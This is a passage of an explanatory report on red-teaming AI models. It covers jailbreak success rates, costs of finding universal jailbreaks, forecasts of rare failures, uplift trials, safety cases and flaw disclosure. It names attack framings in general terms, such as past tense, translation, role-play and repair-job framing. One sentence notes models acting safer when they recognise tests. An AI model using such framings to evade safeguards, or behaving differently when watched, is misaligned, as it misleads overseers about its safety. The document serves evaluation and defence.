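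The gap between 44% and 1% is too large for plausible judging errors to explain, but such errors might explain the order of the best two models. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would account for half of a 1% score. The test also used only single prompts, while Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as agents that write and run code, because that is how attackers use them. The low scores don't rule out much higher ones in a longer attack.

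### Measuring effort

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort the successes took. The most intuitive measure of effort is the time an expert needs to find a working jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, where Davies leads the red team, describes a 40-fold difference. Expert time also shows which safeguards a developer has worked on. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes.

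The hours an expert needs to break a model are hard to compare because they depend on who the expert is, what access the developer gave and how lucky the expert's first ideas were. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one success after six hours is compatible with an average time to success anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. A developer that wants to show its new model is twice as hard to break needs several experts working separately, and should report those who ran out of time as well as those who succeeded.

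Queries are easier to count, but two attacks that send the target the same number of queries may use very different amounts of compute, since one may use a second model to write and judge every attempt.

Different attack methods can be compared by their cost per success. If an attempt costs 2 cents and works 1.4% of the time, each success costs about $1.43 on average. An attack that works 10% of the time but costs $5 per attempt comes to $50 per success, so the attack with the lower success rate is cheaper per success. The average doesn't show which requests never succeed at any price, so it should be reported with the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

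*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. Finding a jailbreak that worked in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for cyber misuse alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

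These prices are useful for ranking models that faced the same attack, but they don't establish that breaking GPT-5.6 Sol costs $14,000, given how often UK AISI's experts got past that model's safeguards. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's software, that it withheld some attacks, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

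For the 40-hour plan, the testers should record the hours, queries and money spent on every method, including those that fail. The plan scores a claim as refuted whether an attack succeeds in hour 39 after $1,900 of spending or in 20 minutes for $3, but these are different problems for the developer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can't send a billion test prompts before release, so researchers have looked for ways to predict large-scale results from small tests. One kind of forecast covers an attacker who keeps repeating the same requests. The obvious method estimates p for each request from, say, 100 attempts and puts it into the formula. This predicts too few successes, because a request that fails all 100 times gets an estimated p of zero when its true p may be one in 500.

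Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one. They fit the curve to the results of 100 attempts per request and use it to estimate how many requests would remain unbroken after 1,000. Once the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase multiplies the share of unbroken requests by a constant factor. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and that factor is one half, then 1,000 attempts should break 80%, and 10,000 should break 90%.

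*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where this pattern, called a power law, comes from. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests falls much more slowly because the sample contains some requests with tiny values of p, which still haven't succeeded long after the rest have. One model in the study, a version of Llama 3 8B, had no such group of requests and didn't follow the power law, so a forecaster should check for the pattern rather than assume it.

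Feng and colleagues tested their method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. That is impressive for a tenth of the data, but the method forecasts only the judge's verdicts. For the same attack on the same model, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% of requests under one judge and 88% under the other. At least one of those rates must be wrong, yet the method predicted both quite well.

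In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast whether any of, say, 100,000 new requests would produce a harmful output when 1,000 similar ones all failed to do so in a test. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply contains the harmful output. A request that has never produced that output in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the requests with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk.

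The method extends the trend in the ten highest values from the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth highest has a probability of 10^−4 and the highest has 10^−3. Between the top 1% of requests and the top 0.1%, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have an exponent of 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.6%. The worst of 100,000 should have an exponent of about 1.7, or 2%. This example uses only two values, while the real method fits a line through all ten. An attacker who found the worst of the 100,000 requests would need about 50 tries for it to work, although no request in the test worked more than once in 1,000 tries.

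They tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release may only need to know whether the risk is nearer one in 100 or one in a million. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence. Across all the tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests rather than to the worst ones.

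For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's log-probabilities, which outside evaluators often can't get. That probability understates the risk because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. When they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request's success rate would exceed 50%. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and newer techniques, such as the one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), are meant to estimate very small probabilities with fewer samples by working with the model's activations.

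Both forecasts assume that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt, and forecast no further than about 1,000 times the size of the test. Their approach suits a risk such as a customer-service model that occasionally gives dangerous advice to ordinary users, whose questions next month will probably resemble this month's. It is much less suited to the skilled attacker in the 40-hour plan, who will abandon any kind of request that isn't working. A developer concerned about that attacker learns more by adding one good tester than by improving the forecast curve.

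## What red-team findings establish and what they cannot

If even one of the ten testers finds a method that meets the written plan's definition of failure, the 40-hour claim is false. If none of them does, the claim may be true, or a better tester might have succeeded within the 40 hours.

A reproducible red-team success proves that a failure exists, at least in the version tested and with the access the testers had. Someone still has to rule out a mistake in the test, like the programming error behind the one apparent success in Anthropic's bounty. An unsuccessful search proves only that these testers didn't find a failure with the access and budget they had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because the result can depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds they attempted and the tools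 available to the model.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A failed search is evidence that a system is strong if the same search would probably have succeeded against a weak one. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a reference system known to have the problem. In the 40-hour plan, the organisers could also give the testers an older version of the assistant with a vulnerability that the developer has since fixed, without saying which version is which. If nine of the ten testers break the old version and none breaks the new one, the developer has good evidence that the new one is stronger. If only two break the old version, the group's failure to break the new one is weak evidence. The old vulnerability should be about as hard to find as the ones the developer worries about, because an easier one would overstate the testers' ability. Kaur writes that laboratories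 routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

Testers who break nearly everything have the opposite problem. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team breaks 90% of dangerously weak systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. It fails against 10% of the weak systems and 15% of the acceptable ones, so one failure favours "acceptable" by a factor of only 1.5. Five separate failed campaigns give a factor of about 7.6, which is less than the factor of nine that one failed campaign can give when the team breaks weak systems but seldom acceptable ones.

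A clean result on a fixed list of prompts is more informative about common failures than rare ones. Kaur works through the example of a list of 520 prompts. A clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A single failure would prove that the model can fail, but it would still favour 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate should produce about five failures. These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many benchmark prompts are rewordings of one another. If the list had 25 versions of each template and their results were even slightly correlated, the 520 prompts could provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

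A clean benchmark result can support a claim about a common failure, such as insulting replies, but it provides almost no evidence about a rare catastrophic one.

### From a harmful answer to harm in the world

Feffer and colleagues note that testers routinely ask models how to build a bomb, although Wikipedia and popular fiction contain related information. A model that answers has broken its developer's rules, but it may not have given the user anything they couldn't already find.

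*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a proposal from researchers at MIT, would measure harmful capability uplift, which it defines as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model beyond what conventional tools allow. An experiment needs three conditions: people working with a search engine and other ordinary tools, people working with the model, and the model working alone. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether the people using the model contributed anything or just passed on its output.

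The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 10% of novices complete a task unaided and 25% complete it with the model, the ratio is 2.5. If nobody can do it unaided but some can with the model, the ratio is infinite, which the proposal treats as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. Evaluators should publish the underlying rates too, because rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5.

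Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins. Under the proposal, a stand-in would be acceptable only if performance on it predicted performance on similar tasks, with a suggested minimum of explaining a quarter of the variation in that performance. That is a low bar for a decision about biological weapons, since three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

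The proposal also reverses the usual priorities of behavioural research, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. If it finds no significant difference, the researchers shouldn't claim safety unless they can show any effect falls below a limit they set in advance. Most earlier work would fall short of these standards. Of the nine evaluations the proposal lists, four give no sample size and only one released its data.

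*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much larger trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models tended to get further through the individual steps. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%), though this difference could be due to chance.

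One of the trial's authors writes in an account published by METR (2026) that the result surprised many experts. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from those models on that workflow, but it can't exclude a doubling. This null result is useful because readers can see from the interval how large an effect the trial could have missed.

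Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better still. Collecting a model's answers to biology questions is closer to this study than to the laboratory trial, so a red-teamer who does so may overestimate what a novice could do at a bench.

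The gap may be closing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported from transcripts of the laboratory trial that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with a current model.

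Uplift also depends on who gets the help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a lone actor may be unable to act on what they learn from a model, while an organised group can use the same information by pooling skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

The choice of baseline also changes what a trial measures. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with a web search. This comparison is a sensible way to measure what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, but it would show no difference between two equally dangerous models. Reflection acknowledges that the results weren't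 statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

Uplift trials take months, so they can't replace red-teaming before every release. The MIT proposal suggests forecasting uplift from benchmark scores and running a trial only when the forecast is high. Such forecasts can't yet be trusted much because there are so few comparable trials to base them on. For now, researchers can take the answers that look most dangerous to red-teamers and test whether they help anyone.

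### From the tested version to the one people use

A clean result doesn't carry over to the next version of a model, because further training can change behaviour in either direction. GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, yet AISI found it more prone to unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. A known failure is more useful than a clean result when testing the next version, because testers at least know what to try first.

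Red-teaming a model on its own doesn't establish how a product built on it will behave. CSET gives the example of hacking, where the danger depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone can't show. CSET suggests adding limited releases to small groups, like beta tests of ordinary software, so that red-teamers can see how people use the product.

The prompts can also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. By one measure, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some difference is expected because most users aren't attacking anything. Comparing the test prompts with those of real attackers is more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts.

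### From a blocked attack to a fixed weakness

When a developer trains a model to refuse a successful attack prompt, the model may learn only to recognise the wording. Kaur calls this behavioural safety and contrasts it with structural safety, in which the model avoids the harm however the request is worded. Attackers have got around refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play.

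To find out which kind of safety a patch has produced, testers should first reword the old attack and then try methods the developer didn't train against. CSET suggests counting the characters or words testers have to change before a prompt works on the new version. If changing three words is enough, the patch has blocked only a specific wording. The patch has achieved more if experts need a new idea and several days to get past it, though the weakness may remain, as it did in GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes.

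### From tested risks to untested ones

Resistance to one kind of misuse is poor evidence of resistance to another. Davies reports that experts needed much longer for biological misuse than for other harmful content. More capable models aren't reliably safer either. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

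The distribution of findings can also mislead. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get. If 80 of 100 reported failures involve insults, insults may be the model's worst problem or just the quickest failures to find. A report should therefore list the risks that testers knowingly left untested, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

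### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, on OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two of Anthropic's Claude models and the systems attacked at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

The six exercises had little in common. Some looked for threats to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Reports on two of them mention six or seven months of testing before release, whereas crowdworkers and contestants in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Only three of the exercises' reports include examples of what the testers found, and none gives the full cost.

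Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing the problems, but the developers often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues worry that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval. Developers could guard against this by stating in advance which findings would delay a release.

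The papers varied just as much. Feffer and colleagues counted 69 that dealt only with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, which people define differently. Another 19 dealt only with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context. They conclude that researchers have put too much effort into dissentive risks. The division is debatable, since it treats bomb-making instructions as a matter of context but phishing material as always unacceptable.

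They recommend that every report state at least four things:

- the resources the exercise used
- whether it met goals set beforehand
- what the developer did about the findings
- what other evaluations the system has had

They also suggest questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, such as how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match the adversary's, and who is responsible for each fix.

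*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes the charge of theatre further, arguing that such theatre fits a pattern in which companies acknowledge a concern and then point to work already under way on it.

Red-teaming is usually described as one layer of evidence among several. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a more complete set of tools. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Anthropic has described it as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it an effective way to identify vulnerabilities but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss them.

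Feffer and colleagues largely agree. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they object only to treating it as a cure for every risk. But the reply works only if the other layers exist. A developer that offers red-teaming as its main evidence can't defend a limited result by saying red-teaming was never meant to be enough.

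Practice has improved since 2024. UK AISI's process for testing safeguards starts with written requirements, which addresses the complaint about vague goals. Anthropic estimated how many hours people spent on its bounty, and OpenAI published how quickly UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. Some outside evaluators can now publish without a developer's veto.

Reporting is still poor. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. Outside evaluators also still can't stop a release, which Feffer and colleagues identified as the weakness of external teams.

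### How findings enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers already write them in fields such as defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm, or that safeguards will keep people from using an ability it has.

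A developer making the second argument can't honestly say that no jailbreak exists, since UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that getting past the safeguards takes more time than most attackers will spend. The paper, co-written by UK AISI researchers, considers a hypothetical developer and attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

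To measure attacker effort, experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get useful answers, and the developer scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unprotected model would give). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour. In the 40-hour plan, these curves would be more informative than the number of testers who succeeded.

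**Detection.** Constantly banning the red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer lets them continue but tells them when they would have lost their accounts. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the first team's recorded time for each ban. Experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use.

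To assess the remaining risk, the developer estimates how many people would attempt the harm each year, how long they would keep trying, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer. For example, if an attacker with an unprotected assistant would need 30 days to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the attacker now needs 90 days to reach the same chance.

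Suppose 100 novices try each year. Forty would persist for 30 days but only five for 90, and each one who persists has a 1% chance of success. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.4 a year to 0.05. If there would be 0.03 successes a year with no assistant at all, the protected assistant adds 0.02, or one every 50 years. The unprotected one would add 0.37. The developer multiplies the added successes by the expected damage and compares the answer with the limit it has set. (These numbers are invented, and the full model lets the chance of success grow gradually with time.)

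If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, most of the extra 60 days disappears. In the example, the red team therefore keeps working after release, and can look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets. The developer commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month of learning that the risk is heading above the limit. Attackers need time to exploit a jailbreak, so the risk rises gradually. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, it took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

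That margin depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where an attacker needs only a few requests or can do damage within days. Some cyberattacks fit that description. A novice may not find a jailbreak as fast as UK AISI's experts do, but can copy one that an expert has published.

Red-teaming can supply some of the premises in this argument but not others.

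| Premise | What red-teaming can contribute | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the safeguards takes a certain time | A direct measurement | Evidence that the testers are at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as the attackers |
| Bans slow attackers down | The time needed to get a new account | Expert judgement about illegal methods |
| The test requests cover what an attacker needs | Very little | Threat modelling by specialists in the subject |
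| The model would help a novice if unprotected | Examples of harmful answers | Capability tests and human uplift trials |
| Few people would try, and most would give up | Nothing | Records of past attempts and expert estimates |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Very little | Records of ordinary use and research on model internals |
| The developer will notice a new jailbreak and act within a month | Attacks that test the monitoring | Practice drills, past response times and outside checks on the company |
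| No other route to serious harm matters | Unexpected findings from open-ended searches | Capability tests across many kinds of harm |

The premises that red-teaming can't supply may matter most. In the invented example, if ten novices rather than five would persist for 90 days, the protected assistant would add 0.07 successes a year instead of 0.02, even though the red team's measurements would be the same. For several such premises, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment".

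In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That premise has also become harder to defend, because models now often recognise tests. A model that refuses more firmly when a conversation looks like red-teaming would make its safeguards seem stronger than they are.

Developers can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic figures, such as assuming that every novice is as good as the best red-teamer. Clymer and colleagues warn against too much pessimism, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms burden companies unnecessarily. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. To use one, a developer must at least write down how many attackers it expects and how long it thinks they will persist, so critics can dispute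 those numbers.

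## Reporting findings and getting them fixed

Suppose one of the ten testers, in hour 31, gets the assistant to help with seven of the ten prepared break-ins by presenting each step as a repair job. The tester now has only a long transcript. Other people have to confirm what happened, decide how much it matters, fix it and check the fix. They also have to decide how much to tell the public, which includes anyone who might copy the method.

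### From transcript to closed finding

A second person should first repeat the attack from the tester's written instructions, using a new account. The report should give the success rate, such as eight of ten runs. Removing parts of the prompt until the attack stops working also helps, because the parts the attack needs probably show what the safeguards missed.

The developer needs to know exactly what the tester attacked. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers said they need more information than this. A flaw in Claude, for example, may appear in only one version or mode, or only on Anthropic's website, through its API or in another company's product.

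Severity depends on how much harm an attack could do and who could carry it out. Testers should record the time and money spent finding an attack separately from what it takes to repeat it. This attack took 31 hours to find, but someone with the instructions might repeat it in ten minutes for $3. Companies and coordinators that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the finder has published the attack or is about to, because publication makes a fix more urgent. Of the 12 systems, only Google's and CERT's collect this information. CERT is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws.

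The tester then informs the developer privately. A commissioned tester has a named contact, but an outsider may have to choose among two or three company addresses. Testers should not attach child sexual abuse material as evidence, because possessing or submitting it may be illegal. They should ask the appropriate authorities how to report it.

A red team's contract might give the developer 30 days to fix a problem before the team publishes its findings, with an extension only if the developer can show progress. A dispute over the problem's severity shouldn't extend the deadline.

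To fix the problem, the developer might retrain the model, add a filter or restrict which accounts can run code. A patch may block only the old wording, so the original tester should get more time, perhaps ten hours, to find a way around it. Someone who hasn't seen the first method should try too. The testers should also check that a hospital's security staff can still get help scanning their own network. If testers can't examine the final version, as happened to UK AISI with GPT-5.5, the report should describe the flaw as "reportedly fixed" and leave the finding open.

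The public can learn that the claim was false, what kind of trick worked, how long it took and whether the fix held without seeing the prompts. UK AISI, summarising the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, calls this "selective disclosure". Evaluators state their purpose and methods but withhold jailbreak details and sensitive biological or cyber test data, which makes misuse harder and keeps the test questions out of future training data.

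SecureBio has published rules for what it withholds from its findings. It withholds protected intellectual property and any material that is on a list of hazardous biology topics or that outside advisers consider dangerous. Developers may not remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether anything it has withheld affects its conclusions.

### What a report should contain

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists six things a reader needs to judge an evaluation. Transluce's *Governance* page describes an earlier standard and checklist, AEF-1, published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. A separate standard, STREAM, covers the information that shows whether an evaluation was rigorous, so far mainly for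 chemical and biological weapons.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar openness from evaluators who work inside AI developers. The table combines OpenAI's six items with three from the Forum and fills them in with invented entries for the 40-hour test.

| What the report should state | Example | Source |
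|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant gives no sustained help with cyber misuse to a skilled attacker within 40 hours | OpenAI |
| Content of the test | Ten break-ins to a practice network, involving web servers, email and cloud storage | OpenAI |
| Tested system | The customer product of 1 March, with browsing, code execution, filters and account monitoring | OpenAI |
| Budget | 40 hours, five accounts and $2,000 per tester; the successful method took 31 hours and $640 | OpenAI |
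| Elicitation | Handwritten prompts, then a harness that applied the method to every task | OpenAI |
| Validity checks | Two people read every successful transcript and threw out one success caused by a broken task | OpenAI |
| Access and terms | Ordinary accounts only; the developer paid a fixed fee | AI Evaluator Forum |
| Limits on publication | The exact prompts stay private for 60 days, which doesn't affect the conclusions | AI Evaluator Forum |
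| Conflicts of interest | One tester has applied for a job with the developer | AI Evaluator Forum |

OpenAI's list covers how the evaluators ran the test but leaves out who paid them, what the developer refused to show them and who could edit the report. Those are the facts most likely to embarrass a developer. In its letter, the Forum asks for openness about methods too, but in much less detail than OpenAI's list, so a commissioner should require both sets of disclosures.

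AEF-1 also has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman notes that METR answered no for its November assessment of Anthropic although one evaluator was discussing a job there. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than that question required.

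He also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the arrangement. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, both gaps would be easy to close by adopting the four-year rule and extending the ban on control to competitors.

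### Flaws that affect several developers

Most people who find a flaw in an AI system have no contract with anyone. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they usually email the developer and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, makes three main proposals for an alternative (MIT Media Lab, *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*).

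The first is a standard flaw report, with fields borrowed from software security that help the recipient reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. People who find flaws would follow rules such as not harming users and protecting their privacy.

The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes, which give outsiders an authorised way to report flaws and legal protection when they use it. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets) recommends making disclosure the default and adding bounties. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it would profit from this, but such programmes have a long record in software.

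The third and most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would report each flaw to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

The case for a central hub is that a single AI flaw can affect several developers. With most software bugs, the finder can usually report the problem to the company that wrote the code, and fixing that code solves it. But a jailbreak may work on models from six developers that share no code. If one of them fixes it within 30 days and the finder then publishes, the other five are exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to contact each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day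 or more.

It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define one as conditions that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if nobody has acted maliciously or suffered harm. This definition covers a medical model that is less accurate for one ethnic group, which a software security team might not consider its responsibility. But a developer can always deny having an implicit policy. Even explicit rules can be confusing. Google's security programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and sends complaints about content to other channels.

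Parts of the 2025 plan now exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have ways to report flaws, though their rules differ. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow public disclosure but only three accept anonymous reports. The forms range from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

In July 2026, Longpre and others released FLARE-AI, a free demonstration tool for producing the standard report. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests which developers, security agencies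 and databases should receive it. Reporters cannot submit abuse material through the tool, which directs them to the authorities instead.

The hub is the least finished part. The FLARE-AI paper describes sending one report to dozens of organisations, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that only a few had agreed to receive reports directly at launch. There is also no evidence yet that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

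FLARE-AI stores no reports, so attackers can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. But this also means it can't show which developers ignored a report, and that public record was half the purpose of the proposed centre. A hub could perhaps keep such a record safely by publishing the date, recipients and status of each report and leaving the details of the attack with the developers.

### How often developers respond in public

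The largest attempt to find out what developers do with outside findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three co-authors published it on 18 November 2026. Casper had already publicly supported stronger outside evaluation by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

The team collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using the developers' standards was a good choice, because a company cannot easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy describes.

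Of these findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

The 86% depends on a strict definition of a response. The company must have publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If a developer blocks a jailbreak the day after an evaluator reports it but never says so publicly, that doesn't count as a response. A system card that says only "we strengthened our safeguards after external testing" probably wouldn't count either. The mitigation must also be proportionate, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a new filter meets that standard for a universal jailbreak.

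A finding published in August 2026 also had at most about three months to draw a response before the study appeared. A company that fixed a flaw before the evaluator's report came out may have seen no reason to announce the fix afterwards.

We can't tell from public evidence how many serious findings developers fixed quietly, so the study doesn't show that they left 86% unfixed. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 77 serious findings, or 43% of the total, would still lack an adequate response; if they had dealt with nine in ten, about 15 would. A public response also doesn't prove that a fix worked, as UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed.

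Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That is a serious criticism even if most of the flaws are gone, because a customer or regulator can't rely on a fix that nobody has announced. OpenAI credited UK AISI and described its own response to the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks without publishing the jailbreaks themselves, which suggests that developers who fear helping attackers can still announce fixes.

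According to the study, 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had a documented influence on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The study compares the accountability of AI evaluators with that of oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Existing rules in three of these industries provide examples of such mechanisms.

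An EU regulation on reporting aviation safety incidents (No 376/2014) sets deadlines for companies. When an airline's analysis of an incident reveals a safety risk, the airline has 30 days to send the regulator any preliminary results and the action it plans to take. Final results are normally due within three months.

The US Food and Drug Administration can send a drug manufacturer a warning letter asking it to explain in writing, within 15 working days, how it will correct a violation. The agency can later issue a close-out letter, but only after it has checked the corrections. An AI developer can usually declare a flaw in its own system fixed without such a check.

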